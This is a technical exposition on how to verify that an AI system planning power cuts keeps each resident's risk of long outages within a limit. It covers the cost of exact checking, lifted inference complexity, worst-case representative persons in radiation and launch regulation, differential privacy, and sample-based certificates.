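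To preserve the tie, the modeller can treat the resident and carer as a single unit with four states: both on, both off, only the resident on, or only the carer on. A street that always loses power as a whole can also be a single unit. But if every street is a unit, the region has 20,000 units instead of 1,000,000, and the random fluctuations are larger. If the small model cut off whole streets of 50 people at the same rates, the error term would grow by a factor of about seven, to 0.13.

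Bortolussi and Hillston require each rule to move a fixed number of people, however large the population is. A storm that cuts off a tenth of the region breaks this requirement, and its effects do not average out as the population grows.

Suppose the tagged resident's expected number of one-hour cuts is 10 in one stormy month out of 100 and 0.47 in other months. The overall average is still about 0.56, so a fluid model that uses average rates gives a risk of about 0.0007. But in a stormy month, the resident has more than a 60 percent chance of going over 8 hours, which brings the true risk to about 0.007. The modeller has to solve a separate equation for each kind of weather and average the resulting risks. If nobody can assign probabilities to the weather, the verifier must use the highest of these risks.

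## The cost of checking every person by computation

A verifier can check 1,000,000 residents one at a time as long as they do not affect one another. If they do affect one another, the model has to describe many people at once, and no computer could list all their joint states. Searching for a proof takes additional computation, which can be large even for a single resident.

### Small checks and joint states

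If each street's cuts depend only on its own equipment, a resident has 19 possible states, as in the hourly model described earlier. Each state leads to at most two others in the next hour, so calculating one resident's risk over 720 hours takes about 27,000 multiplications. Checking a million residents takes about 27 billion multiplications, or about half a minute on a processor that does a billion a second. People on the same street share a result, so one check for each of the 20,000 streets would be enough, and would take about half a second.

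If the AI system instead compares residents' lost hours before it chooses whom to cut off, the state must include everyone's hours. Two residents have 19² = 361 joint states, and ten have about 6 trillion.

If residents are exchangeable, the model can keep only the number of people in each state. *Lifted Algorithms for Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Sampling* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of ways to divide N people among m states as C(N + m − 1, m − 1), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The table applies this formula to a million residents. The four states could be power on or off, with a charged or an empty battery.

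| What the model keeps | Number of states |
|---|---|
| One resident with 4 states | 4 |
| Counts of residents in 4 states | 1.7×10¹⁷ |
| One tagged resident with 4 states, and counts of the rest | 6.7×10¹⁷ |
| Counts of residents in 19 states | 1.6×10⁹² |
| Every resident separately, with 4 states each | 4^1,000,000, or about 10^602,060 |

There are far fewer count vectors than joint states, but still too many to list. At a billion a second, a computer would need more than five years to go through all 1.7×10¹⁷ of them once, and it would have to do this for each of the month's 720 hours. Following one tagged resident only multiplies the number by four. Recording more about everyone increases it much more, as the row with 19 states shows. Comparing the region with a baseline requires two copies of it, which squares these numbers.

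### Searching for a proof

Suppose Anna's power supply depends on 40 switches, and an engineer wants to show that no combination of settings allowed by the software can leave her without power. There are about a trillion combinations, and a computer that tries a billion a second could get through them in under 20 minutes. With 80 switches, it would need about 38 million years.

This is an example of Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any setting of yes-or-no variables meets a list of conditions. Programs that solve SAT problems skip most combinations and often finish quickly, but no known algorithm is fast in every case.

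A proof is often much easier to check than to find. A developer can therefore run the search once and give auditors a certificate to check.

### Avoiding the full list of states

Some proofs do not depend on how many people there are. Suppose the AI system's code never starts a planned cut for anyone who has already lost more than 5 hours, and every planned cut ends within 3 hours. Any given resident had lost at most 5 hours when their last planned cut began, so planned cuts cannot take them past 8 hours. Nothing in this argument is specific to that resident, so it covers everyone in a region of any size.

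Such a proof is harder if the rule has an exception. In a severe shortage, every street that still has power might already have lost more than 5 hours. The engineer then has to show that this is unlikely enough, and its probability depends on everybody's lost hours together.

Symmetry reduction lumps together joint states that differ only by swapping exchangeable people. Three homes with four states each have 64 joint states, but only 20 if the verifier just counts how many homes are in each state. If it keeps Anna's home separate and merges only the other two, there are 40.

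If people differ, the modeller can again divide them into types. Three kinds of power line, and homes with or without a battery, give six types, so six checks can replace a million if everyone of the same type also has the same surroundings and starting state. But types enlarge a joint model, because it has to count how many people of each type are in each state. If each person can be in one of four states, two types of 500,000 people have 4.3×10³² combinations of counts, compared with 1.7×10¹⁷ for a single type of a million people.

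An assume-guarantee proof divides the region into parts, each with guarantees that the others can rely on. Suppose the central system is guaranteed to send each street at most two cut orders a month, and each street's equipment is guaranteed to restore power within 4 hours of an order. Together, these guarantees limit everyone on the street to 8 hours without power a month. An engineer can prove the central guarantee from the central program alone. The street's model represents the rest of the region only as two orders that could arrive at any time.

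Promises can also be probabilistic. If the central promise fails with probability at most 0.0004, and the street's promise fails with probability at most 0.0005 when the central one holds, then each resident's risk is at most 0.0009 by the union bound.

These proofs can become circular. Mill Street might restore power in time only if Station Road does not overload their shared transformer, and Station Road might depend on Mill Street in the same way. The engineer can avoid this circularity by proving that each street meets its guarantee in any hour if both streets met theirs in all earlier hours.

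Parameterised verification means trying to prove a property for every possible number of people. Sometimes it is enough to check systems up to a small size, called a cutoff. Suppose homes share a backup generator that only one may use at a time. If two homes could ever use it at once, the same sequence of events would still be possible with all the other homes' moves deleted, so checking two homes is enough.

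Larger regions may break the 8-hour limit even if every small region meets it, so the limit may have no useful cutoff. Suppose a storm disconnects every home in a region and one crew reconnects them one at a time, taking 2 hours for each. The fourth home waits 8 hours and the fifth waits 10. A verifier that checked only regions of up to four homes would find no violation, although every larger region has at least one.

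### Lifted inference

Lifted inference uses symmetry in models that consist of logical rules and weights. Suppose each household either turns its heating down when the operator asks or does not, and friends always make the same choice. Write A(x) for "x turns the heating down" and F(x, y) for "x and y are friends". The rule is

for all x and y, if A(x) and F(x, y), then A(y).

A possible world makes every fact in the model either true or false. Three households have three facts about heating and three about friendship, which gives 64 possible worlds. The rule is satisfied in 28 of them, and all three households turn their heating down in 8 of those 28. If the 28 worlds are equally likely, the probability that all three turn their heating down is 8/28, or about 0.29. Weighted first-order model counting generalises this calculation by giving each world a weight and adding up the weights.

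There is no need to list the worlds. Suppose k households turn their heating down. Two households that make the same choice may or may not be friends, so there are two possibilities for each such pair. Households that choose differently cannot be friends. The number of worlds that obey the rule is therefore

the sum over k from 0 to N of C(N, k) × 2^(k(k − 1)/2 + (N − k)(N − k − 1)/2).

For three households, the sum is 8 + 6 + 6 + 8 = 28. For a million households, it has only 1,000,001 terms, although there are 2^500,000,500,000 possible worlds. The largest terms have about 150 billion digits, so a program would probably use rounded logarithms. A sound verifier would then have to allow for the rounding error.

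A set of rules is domain-liftable if an algorithm can do this calculation in time polynomial in the number of people, with the rules and weights fixed. Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that a set of rules is domain-liftable if each rule has at most two variables, as the heating rule does (x and y). *Weighted First-Order Model Counting in the Two-Variable Fragment With Counting Quantifiers* (Kuželka, 2020) extended the result to allow phrases such as "exactly k" and "at most k", so a model can require every home to have exactly one transformer.

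Three variables can make the problem much harder. In *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting* (2014), Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues proved that some three-variable rules are #P₁-complete. This puts them among the hardest problems in #P₁, the class of counting problems whose only input is a number, here the number of people. *Weighted model counting beyond two-variable logic* (2018) gives a related result about quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there is" at the start of a rule. The calculation always takes polynomial time for rules with fewer than three quantifiers, but every pattern of three or more includes a #P₁-complete case.

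A modeller can sometimes rewrite a rule to use fewer variables. For example, "If x and y share transformer z and z fails, both lose power" has three variables. "If x is connected to z and z fails, x loses power" has two, and it has the same effect when applied to every home.

The rules also have to stay fixed. Beame and colleagues show that if the rules are part of the input, the problem is #P-complete even with two variables, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of any SAT problem. This matters for a model of a whole month, because lifting makes it easier to add people but not hours. If the model stores a separate fact for whether a resident has power in each of the 720 hours, there are 2^720 possible types of resident, or about 5.5×10²¹⁶.

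### People in order

Many models need an order, such as the order in which a crew reconnects homes. The rule that keeps an order consistent needs three variables: if Anna comes before Ben and Ben comes before Carl, then Anna comes before Carl. *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (Tóth, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the calculation still takes polynomial time if the algorithm handles the order directly instead of using a three-variable rule.

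The algorithm adds people one at a time and stores a total weight for each set of type counts. In the heating example, suppose three households have agreed to the request and two have refused. A sixth household that agrees may be friends with any of the three that agreed but with neither of the two that refused, so adding it multiplies the number of worlds by 2³ = 8. Each new household comes after all the earlier ones, so the algorithm can apply any rule about who comes before whom at this step. If the order is unknown, it calculates the total for one order and multiplies by the number of possible orders. With p types and N people, the running time grows at most in proportion to N^(p+1).

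Adding a second order, as a region might by ranking homes both by medical need and by distance from the repair depot, makes the problem #P₁-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in #P₁. Tóth and colleagues also prove that the calculation takes polynomial time again if the model includes one complete order and, for the other, only which home comes immediately after which. The model could then include which home is next on the crew's route, but not whether one home comes before another much later on the route.

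### Why facts about pairs cost more

Facts about one person fit easily into this algorithm. If the model records that Anna has a battery, the algorithm allows only types with a battery when it adds her. After that, it counts her like anyone else. Each resident can also have their own probability of refusing the operator's request, because the algorithm uses that probability only once. Wang and colleagues proved in a 2023 paper that computation with any domain-liftable rules still takes polynomial time after a modeller adds facts about single people.

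Now suppose the model records that Ben is Anna's carer. When the algorithm adds Ben, it needs Anna's type, which the counts no longer show. The algorithm therefore has to keep Anna separate from the counts until it has added everyone with a recorded tie to her.

*Tractable Weighted First-Order Model Counting with Bounded Treewidth Binary Evidence* (Kůla, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach. Its algorithm represents each recorded tie as a link in a network, and keeps people separate only while it still needs to account for their ties. In the best arrangement, the most people it has to keep separate at once is the network's treewidth plus 1. The running time is polynomial in the number of people if the treewidth stays below a fixed limit, but it grows exponentially with the treewidth. The table shows how many combinations of four types the algorithm may have to consider for the people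 or objects it keeps separate.

| Recorded ties | Kept separate at once | Combinations of types |
|---|---|---|
| Each disabled resident with one carer, who helps nobody else | 2 | 16 |
| Each of 50 homes with their shared transformer | 2 | 16 |
| Each of 50 homes with all the others | 50 | 1.3×10³⁰ |
| 1,000,000 homes in a square grid, each with its nearest neighbours | 1,001 | about 5×10⁶⁰² |

The second and third rows could describe the same street, so recording a shared cause instead of every pair it affects can reduce the computation needed. In the last row, each home has at most four ties, but the whole network has a treewidth of 1,000. Limiting the number of ties per person therefore does not keep the computation small.

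*On the Complexity and Approximation of Binary Evidence in Lifted Inference* (Van den Broeck and Darwiche, 2013) explains that, for some two-variable models, no algorithm can handle arbitrary facts about pairs in polynomial time unless P = NP. The paper also identifies an exception that does not depend on treewidth, which applies when a few facts about each person describe all the ties between people. For example, if everyone in the north of the region can shelter with anyone in the south, there may be billions of ties, but they can all be described by recording whether each person lives in the north and whether each lives in the south.

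The Boolean rank is the number of such descriptions needed. The north–south example has rank 1, but its treewidth equals the number of people in the smaller group. If a thousand disabled residents each have a different carer, the rank is 1,000 and the treewidth is 1. A modeller can look for either low rank or low treewidth, since each makes the calculation polynomial.

Real networks usually have a high rank. Van den Broeck and Darwiche suggest replacing them with similar networks of lower rank, which changes some of the recorded facts. These changes may have little effect on an average, but they could delete the only link between Anna and her carer, or hide that two homes share a faulty transformer. A sound verifier could use such a replacement only with a proof that the changes never lower anyone's calculated risk.

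Giving each pair its own probability can also make the computation hard. Gribkoff, Van den Broeck and Suciu (2014) study this case in *Understanding the Complexity of Lifted Inference and Asymmetric Weighted Model Counting* and prove that, for one class of two-variable rules, the computation for each set of rules either takes polynomial time or is #P-hard. For example, it takes polynomial time when the rules are that everybody follows every leader and that everybody who follows someone tweets. Removing the negations from the logical form of these two rules makes the problem #P-hard. A modeller therefore cannot judge how hard the computation is just by counting variables.

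### Polynomial time can still be too long

*A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic* (Sun, Klipfel and colleagues, 2026) compares a new algorithm with earlier methods. One test counts the networks in which everyone has exactly five ties, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per run. One earlier method could not get beyond 35 people and another could not get beyond 44, while the new algorithm handled substantially larger networks.

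Even for the new algorithm, the proven limit on running time in this test grows with the twelfth power of the number of people. Doubling the population could multiply the time by 4,096, and a million people could require about 10⁷² steps. The actual time may be much lower, but the proof does not guarantee that.

Kůla and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop. Their program was much faster than three others on a model of friends who influence each other's smoking, with recorded groups of three friends. In another experiment, they fixed the population at 60 and varied the size of the groups. For a region of a million people, lifted inference is therefore more useful for finding which details make a model require a lot of computation than for checking the whole region.

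### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until recently, researchers often used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to argue that faster algorithms were impossible. The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables, takes time exponential in the number of variables. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, and Anthropic independently released another later that month, as Molter (2026) recounts in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*.

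For n variables, the new algorithms take time

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The O means that the exponent may include a constant factor. The algorithms also count solutions, so they refute the counting version of the hypothesis as well.

The improvement is slight at any realistic problem size. For a million variables, with logarithms to base 2 and a constant factor of 1, the exponent would fall from 1,000,000 to about 967,000. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type bring no gain for general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, so they will not speed up the search for a proof about the power grid.

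The refutation does not affect the hardness results for lifted inference, because none of them assumes ETH. The result about arbitrary facts on pairs assumes that P ≠ NP. The results for three variables and for two orders depend on #P₁. Tóth and colleagues note that if every problem in #P₁ had a polynomial-time algorithm, the classes E and NE would be equal. E contains the problems that a computer can solve in time 2^(cn) for some constant c, where n is the input's length, and NE contains those whose solutions it can check within that kind of time limit. *Lower complexity bounds for lifted inference* (Jaeger, 2012) uses a similar assumption to show that no polynomial-time method covers all models made of weighted rules without quantifiers, even if approximate answers are enough.

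Many other lower bounds need a new basis, for which Brunner and colleagues propose the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which dates from 1990. They prove that it is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any constant c below 1. The new algorithms do not contradict this hypothesis, and many old lower bounds still hold under it with slightly smaller exponents.

Molter instead assumes FPT ≠ W[1]. This implies that for any algorithm that finds k people in a network who all have ties to one another, k affects how fast the running time grows with the size of the network, and doesn't just multiply the time by some factor.

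Under this assumption, Molter recovers a lower bound for finding a large group of people with no ties between them (Independent Set). Roughly, any algorithm that takes time polynomial in the size of the network takes time exponential in the network's treewidth. The method of Kůla and colleagues can solve Independent Set, so its exponential dependence on treewidth is probably unavoidable.

### Simulating everyone

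Each run of a simulation follows one possible month, so it does not have to list joint states. With 1,000,000 residents and 720 hours, a run makes 720 million updates. A program that did 100 million updates a second would finish in about 7 seconds. A country of 70 million would take about eight and a half minutes. If each resident has 19 possible states, one byte can store a resident's state, and the whole country needs 70 megabytes.

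Interaction between residents adds much less computation to a simulation than to an exact check. If the AI system ranks residents by the hours they have lost, the program has to sort them each hour, but it still follows only one joint state at a time. However, estimating a risk near 1 in 1,000 takes many runs.

Facts about pairs of people can also take a lot of memory, depending on how the program stores them. A yes-or-no entry for every pair in a region of a million people would take about 62 gigabytes, while a list with one carer for each resident would take about 4 megabytes.

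## Checking the worst-placed person in place of everyone

If a verifier can prove that one person's risk is at least as high as everyone else's, it can check that person's risk instead of calculating a million risks. If that person's risk is at most 1 in 1,000, so is everyone else's. The person can be a real resident or an invented one who combines the disadvantages of several residents.

### When one check covers everyone

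Write zᵢ for person i's record, which contains variables such as how often their street loses power and how long repairs take, and R(z) for the risk that goes with record z. One record is at least as bad as another if it is at least as bad on every variable. The reduction needs two facts:

- If z is at least as bad as z′, then R(z) ≥ R(z′).
- Some record w is at least as bad as every zᵢ.

Therefore R(zᵢ) ≤ R(w) for every person i, so the verifier only has to check that R(w) ≤ r, even if no person has the record w.

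Matched noise gives a simple proof of the first fact. Suppose Station Road loses power in any hour when a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.001, and Mill Street does when its random number is below 0.003. Using the same random numbers for both streets doesn't change either street's risk, but it means Mill Street loses power whenever Station Road does. A Mill Street resident therefore never loses power for fewer hours than a Station Road resident, and so cannot have a lower risk.

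The AI system's policy can change this ordering. If the system makes up for Mill Street's faults by sending all the planned cuts to Station Road, Station Road residents might be at higher risk. The engineer therefore has to prove the first fact for the policy in use, and again if the policy changes.

### When nobody is worst placed in every way

In the table below, cuts start at random, and each street has one disadvantage that the other lacks.

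| Resident | Average cuts a month | Length of each cut | Cuts needed to pass 8 hours | Monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Street | 0.6 | 2 hours | 5 | 0.0004 |
| Hill Road | 0.15 | 4 hours | 3 | 0.0005 |
| Invented resident with the worse value of each | 0.6 | 4 hours | 3 | 0.023 |

Both real streets are within the limit, but the invented resident's risk is 23 times the limit. A verifier that checked only the invented resident would be sound but would reject a safe system.

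A less cautious verifier can check every street for which no other street is as bad or worse on all variables. Each remaining street is then no worse on any variable than at least one checked street. If 20,000 streets differed in two unrelated variables, about 10 of them would need checking on average. With three unrelated variables, about 56 would.

Different people can also be worst placed for different harms. A farmer at the end of a long power line might have the highest risk of losing power for more than 8 hours, while a ventilator user in the city has the highest risk of a cut that outlasts their battery. Checking each of these two people for the harm they are most at risk of is enough if each harm has its own limit, but not if a single limit applies to the chance of suffering either harm. In the following example, the two harms never happen to the same person in the same month.

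| Resident | Risk of more than 8 hours | Risk that a cut outlasts the battery | Risk of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 0.0008 | 0 | 0.0008 |
| Ventilator user in the city | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| Ventilator user in a village | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 |

The villager does not have the highest risk of either harm, but is the only person whose combined risk exceeds a limit of 0.001. Adding the highest risk in each column gives 0.0016, which is a sound upper bound on everyone's combined risk.

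### The representative person in radiation protection

Nobody can directly measure the radiation dose of everyone living near a nuclear site, so regulators check a person who represents the most exposed. The US federal regulation *Dose limits for individual members of the public* (eCFR) limits the dose from a licensed operation to 1 millisievert (mSv) a year for any individual member of the public, not counting natural background radiation or the person's own medical treatment. For comparison, the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year from all sources.

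The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Compliance with dose limits for individual members of the public* (1991) gives operators two ways to show compliance. They can measure or calculate the dose to the individual likely to receive the highest one. Or they can keep concentrations of radioactive material in air and water at the site's boundary below listed values, and show that someone who never left an area open to the public would receive at most 0.02 mSv in any hour and 0.5 mSv in a year from external sources. This person is hypothetical, but the assumption about time is sound because nobody can spend more than the whole year in one place.

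The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations many countries follow, uses a less extreme figure called the representative person. ICRPaedia's *Representative person* (2019) defines this as someone whose dose is representative of the most highly exposed people, "excluding extreme habits". ICRP's *Assessing Dose of the Representative Individual for the Purpose of Radiation Protection* (2005), a consultation draft, explains how to choose the person's characteristics:

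- **Habits.** The person has the average habits of a small group of the most exposed people, not those of its most extreme member.
- **Food.** Without local data, an assessor can assume that the person eats more of a food than 95 percent of the population does. For many staple foods, this is about three times the average.
- **Age.** The assessor calculates doses for a one-year-old, a ten-year-old and an adult.
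- **Location.** The assessment must include the places where radioactive material builds up, which may be far from the site.

The draft warns against choosing an extreme value for every variable. Someone who ate three times the average amount of fish, meat, milk and vegetables would be eating an implausible amount of food. The assessor should therefore assume very high consumption only for the most important source of exposure, and lower consumption for the others. This avoids inventing someone like the resident in the power-cut table, whose risk was far above any real person's.

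But excluding extremes also leaves some people out of the check. When assessors calculate a whole distribution of doses, the draft requires only that a person drawn at random have less than about a 5 percent chance of exceeding the permitted dose. This guarantee is marginal, so almost 500 of 10,000 people near a site could exceed that dose. When assessors instead use a group's average habits and the average dose is close to the limit, the highest dose in the group should preferably be no more than three times the lowest. Someone in a group whose average was exactly 1 mSv could still receive about 1.7 mSv.

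The person with the highest dose may not have the highest risk, either. The ICRP notes that sex, age and individual sensitivity affect a person's risk but are not used to define the dose quantities. ICRPaedia's *Reference Person* explains that the standard measure, effective dose, applies to a conceptual person whose organ doses are averages of a male's and a female's. Someone unusually sensitive to radiation could therefore receive a lower dose than the representative person and still face a higher risk.

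British regulators choose the representative person by surveying people near nuclear sites about what they eat and where they spend their time. They use the answers to build habits profiles. As *RIFE 29, Radioactivity in Food and the Environment, 2023* describes, they calculate a dose for each profile and take the profile with the highest dose as the representative person.

At Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England, the operator assesses one representative person for exposure from the sea and another for exposure on land. Sellafield Ltd's *Environmental Performance Review 2025* (2026) estimates that the marine person received 0.044 mSv in 2025, including 0.032 mSv from time on beaches and 0.011 mSv from seafood. Someone who lives inland and eats local farm produce would have quite different exposures.

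Such assessments can still support a claim about everybody if the doses are low enough. *Radioactivity in Scotland's environment remains well within strict safety limits* (2025), from the Scottish environmental regulator SEPA, states that no member of the public received a dose near the 1 mSv limit from permitted discharges in 2024. The highest dose it reports for Scotland is about 0.02 mSv, so someone with extreme habits would have needed about 50 times that exposure to reach the limit.

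Regulators disagree about how much caution to build in. For releases from nuclear power plants, the NRC assumes a hypothetical person with the maximum exposure from food, time spent nearby and other activities. In July 2026, it argued that its rules had become too cautious and proposed relaxing a constraint on airborne releases from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year, but keeping the 1 mSv limit. It estimated that 70 years at 0.1 mSv a year would add about 0.00035 to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer, compared with about 0.0009 at 0.25 mSv a year.

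### Two limits for rocket launches

American launch rules limit both the total risk of casualties, meaning deaths or serious injuries, and the risk to each individual. eCFR's *Safety criteria* gives separate limits for the general public and for neighbouring operations personnel, who work close to the launch.

| Group | Highest expected number of casualties per launch | Highest risk to any individual per launch | People who could be at the individual limit at once |
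|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Neighbouring operations personnel | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |

The last column is the first limit divided by the second. If more than 100 members of the public each had a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, the launch would break the limit on expected casualties. That limit alone would allow one person a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the individual limit. The power-cut region has no equivalent of the first limit, so all one million residents could be at the individual limit at once.

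The launch rule models a person mainly by location. In a comparison with earthquakes, *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions* describes individual risk as the likelihood that someone in a given location will be injured. An operator can calculate this risk for a person at every point on a map, check the highest value, and clear people from any area where the risk exceeds the limit. The safety criteria do not specify the person's diet or daily routine, which affect the risk from falling debris much less than the risk from eating radioactive fish.

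The limits apply to each launch separately, so the operator does not have to track people from one launch to the next. If someone stays in the most dangerous permitted place for 100 launches a year, their annual risk could be as high as 1 in 10,000.

The current rule also adds up each person's risk from debris, toxic gas and blast waves. An older version, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), applied the one-in-a-million limit to each hazard separately, so an operator could check the worst place for debris and the worst place for toxic gas independently. Now the operator has to add the risks at each place before looking for the highest total, because a place with moderate risks from all three hazards could be the worst.

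### A guarantee that covers every person in a database

Differential privacy is the clearest example of a proved guarantee for each person. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 to limit what published statistics can reveal about the people whose data went into them. Its proofs apply to anyone, so there is no need to identify a worst-placed person.

Let M be an analysis that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two databases that are identical except that D′ leaves out one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

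P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S),

and the inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped. "Every such pair" includes every possible database and every person in it, however unusual their data. The baseline is the same analysis without that person's data.

The set S can represent any harm that follows from the results. Suppose Anna worries that an insurer will use a published analysis to refuse her cover. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so if the chance of a refusal would be 0.001 without her data, it is at most about 0.0011 with her data. This bound holds whatever else the insurer knows, as long as that knowledge does not depend on whether the analysis included Anna.

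An analyst can publish the number of ventilator users in the region after adding Laplace noise, a random amount x drawn with probability density proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Removing one person changes the true count c by at most 1, so the distance |y − c| from any published value y also changes by at most 1. The probability density at y therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε. This bound does not depend on the population size N, so it is the same for a village and a country. At ε = 0.1, the average size of the noise is about 10, which would obscure a count of 5 but hardly affect a count of 10,000.

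The proof depends on knowing which records belong to the same person. If Anna has three records and the analyst treats each as a different person, removing her can change the count by 3. Her guarantee then weakens from a factor of 1.105 to e^0.3, or about 1.35. The ε values of repeated analyses also add up. If an analyst published a new count every hour for 720 hours, each with ε = 0.1, the combined ε would be 72, and the guarantee would give no useful protection.

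A common, looser version of differential privacy adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. An analysis that picks one of 1,000,000 residents at random and publishes that person's entire record meets this version with ε = 0 and δ = 1 in 1,000,000. This bound, like other per-person bounds, can hold even when the analysis exposes someone every time.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

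A program can break the guarantee even if the proof is correct. In 2012, Ilya Mironov showed that common programs for generating Laplace noise could leak the data they were supposed to protect, because computers round numbers in ways the proof doesn't cover.

Researchers have since built programs with proofs that a computer can check. One is SampCert, which de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024) present in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*. It contains more than 12,000 lines of proof in the language Lean. The proofs cover the mathematics of differential privacy and programs that generate whole-number versions of Laplace and Gaussian noise, which avoid the rounding problem. Amazon Web Services uses these programs in its products. The proofs still assume that the computer's source of random bits is good.

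### What differential privacy leaves out

In the textbook *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014), Dwork and Aaron Roth discuss a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows someone smokes may then raise their premiums. The study leaves the smoker worse off, but it would have reached the same conclusion without the smoker's data. Differential privacy does not prevent this harm, and if it did, it would be hard to learn anything useful about smoking.

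Differential privacy therefore limits how much a person's data can increase their risk, but not the risk itself. Suppose an AI system plans a month of power cuts using residents' electricity meter readings, and the whole plan is differentially private with ε = 0.1. If everyone on Mill Street has a 0.05 risk of a long cut because the line is weak, the guarantee still holds, although the risk is 50 times the limit of 0.001. To use differential privacy to prove that each resident's risk is within the limit, a verifier would also have to show that their risk without their own data is at most 0.001/e^0.1, or about 0.0009.

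The guarantee can prevent the system from helping someone. Suppose Anna registers as a ventilator user, and her risk of a long cut would be 0.01 if the system ignored her registration. Because the inequality holds in both directions, the registration can lower her risk only to about 0.009. The system would have to break the privacy guarantee to bring her within the 1-in-1,000 limit.

### When the worst case rules out every policy

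An engineer who invents a worst-placed resident for the power-cut region has to decide how many disadvantages to combine. One possibility, based on the radiation rules, is a person who is always where the harm is. For radiation, this person stays in one place, but power cuts move around, so the equivalent resident would have to move to whichever street has lost power.

That invented resident would make the check useless. Under the earlier rotation through 100 groups, which keeps every real resident within 8 hours, the invented resident would be without power for all 720 hours of the month. No policy could pass if the region had more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of being short of power for over 8 hours in a month. The engineer can avoid this by assuming that the worst-placed resident stays on one street, and by treating people who move as a separate case.

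Assumptions about health can have the same effect. Suppose the specification counts any cut as harmful to someone whose ventilator has no battery, and the engineer doesn't know where such people live. A sound verifier has to cover the case where one lives on every street. Each street's chance of a cut could then be at most 0.001 a month, so the system could cut off an average of at most 20 of the 20,000 streets a month. If the shortage required cuts to more streets than that, every policy would fail.

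The method permits no action when the invented person's risk is above r under every available policy, even if some policy would keep every real person within the limit. The engineer could follow the ICRP and exclude extreme cases, but the certificate would then leave out the people most likely to die in a power cut. A register of ventilator users would be safer. If the users lived on 2,000 known streets, the system could exempt those streets from planned cuts and rotate brief cuts among the other 18,000.

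## Certifying a bound for millions of people from samples

If no resident of the region can be proved to be the worst placed, a verifier can simulate whole months for everyone and count how often each resident goes over 8 hours. Some residents who are over the limit may have low counts by chance, so the certificate includes an upper bound α, here 0.05, on the chance that it is wrong about anyone.

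### The number of runs without a failure

Each run simulates one month and counts as a failure for any resident who loses power for more than 8 hours. Suppose the verifier passes Anna only if she has no failures in n independent runs. If her true risk of failure in a run is above r, her chance of passing is less than (1 − r)ⁿ. To keep this chance at or below α, n has to be at least ln(α)/ln(1 − r), which is close to ln(1/α)/r when r is small.

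With N residents, the verifier has up to N opportunities to pass someone wrongly. The union bound limits the chance of at least one wrong pass, just as it limits the chance that at least one person comes to harm. If each resident gets an equal share of the allowed error, α/N, the shares add up to α and the number of runs is

n ≈ ln(N/α)/r.

| People covered | Error allowed for each | Failure-free runs needed for r = 0.001 |
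|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5×10⁻⁸ | 16,800 |
| 8,000,000,000 | 6.25×10⁻¹² | 25,800 |

Doubling the population adds only about 700 runs, but each run takes longer with more people. At the earlier estimate of about 7 seconds a run, one processor could simulate the region 16,800 times in about 34 hours. For 8 billion people, each run would take the same processor about 16 hours, and 25,800 runs would take about 47 years.

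The limit α covers only bad luck in the sampling, not errors in the world model.

### Why residents have to share the runs

The number of runs grows logarithmically with the number of residents only because every run gives a result for every resident. If the verifier had to collect separate data for each person, it would need 16,800 runs for each of a million residents, or 16.8 billion in total. With two million residents, it would need about 17,500 runs for each, so the total would more than double.

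*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) deals with data that cannot be shared in this way. Cleaveland and colleagues verify a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. They divide the possible distances to the obstacle into bins and use test images to estimate an interval for the detection probability in each bin. With |S| bins, each interval may be wrong with probability at most α/|S|. Each image belongs to only one bin, so narrower bins contain fewer images and give wider intervals. Wider bins contain more images but can group together distances with different detection probabilities, so they widen the intervals further to allow for that.

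Sharing runs makes residents' results dependent, because one storm can affect thousands of them in the same run. This does not weaken the certificate, since the union bound holds under any dependence. Assuming independence would reduce the 16,800 runs by only about 26. The verifier can reduce the number further if it knows that certain people always have identical results. For example, if the 50 residents of each street always lose power together, it needs to divide α among only 20,000 streets, and about 12,900 runs are enough.

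The runs themselves must be independent of one another. The same faulty cable may affect twelve consecutive months from one simulated year, so they provide less evidence than twelve months that the verifier simulates separately. The verifier must also fix the number of runs in advance. Otherwise, an operator could start again with new random numbers whenever a resident failed the check, and would eventually get a set of runs with no failures by luck.

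### Allowing some failures

A test that permits no failures rejects most safe residents. A resident whose true risk is 0.0001, a tenth of the limit, would have 1.7 failures on average in 16,800 runs and an 81 percent chance of at least one. If residents' cuts are independent, each resident would need a true risk of about 3 in a trillion to give a 95 percent chance that all million residents pass.

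The verifier can allow failures if it makes more runs. It passes a resident who has at most c failures in n runs, where c is the largest number that satisfies

P(at most c failures in n runs, if the risk is exactly r) ≤ α/N.

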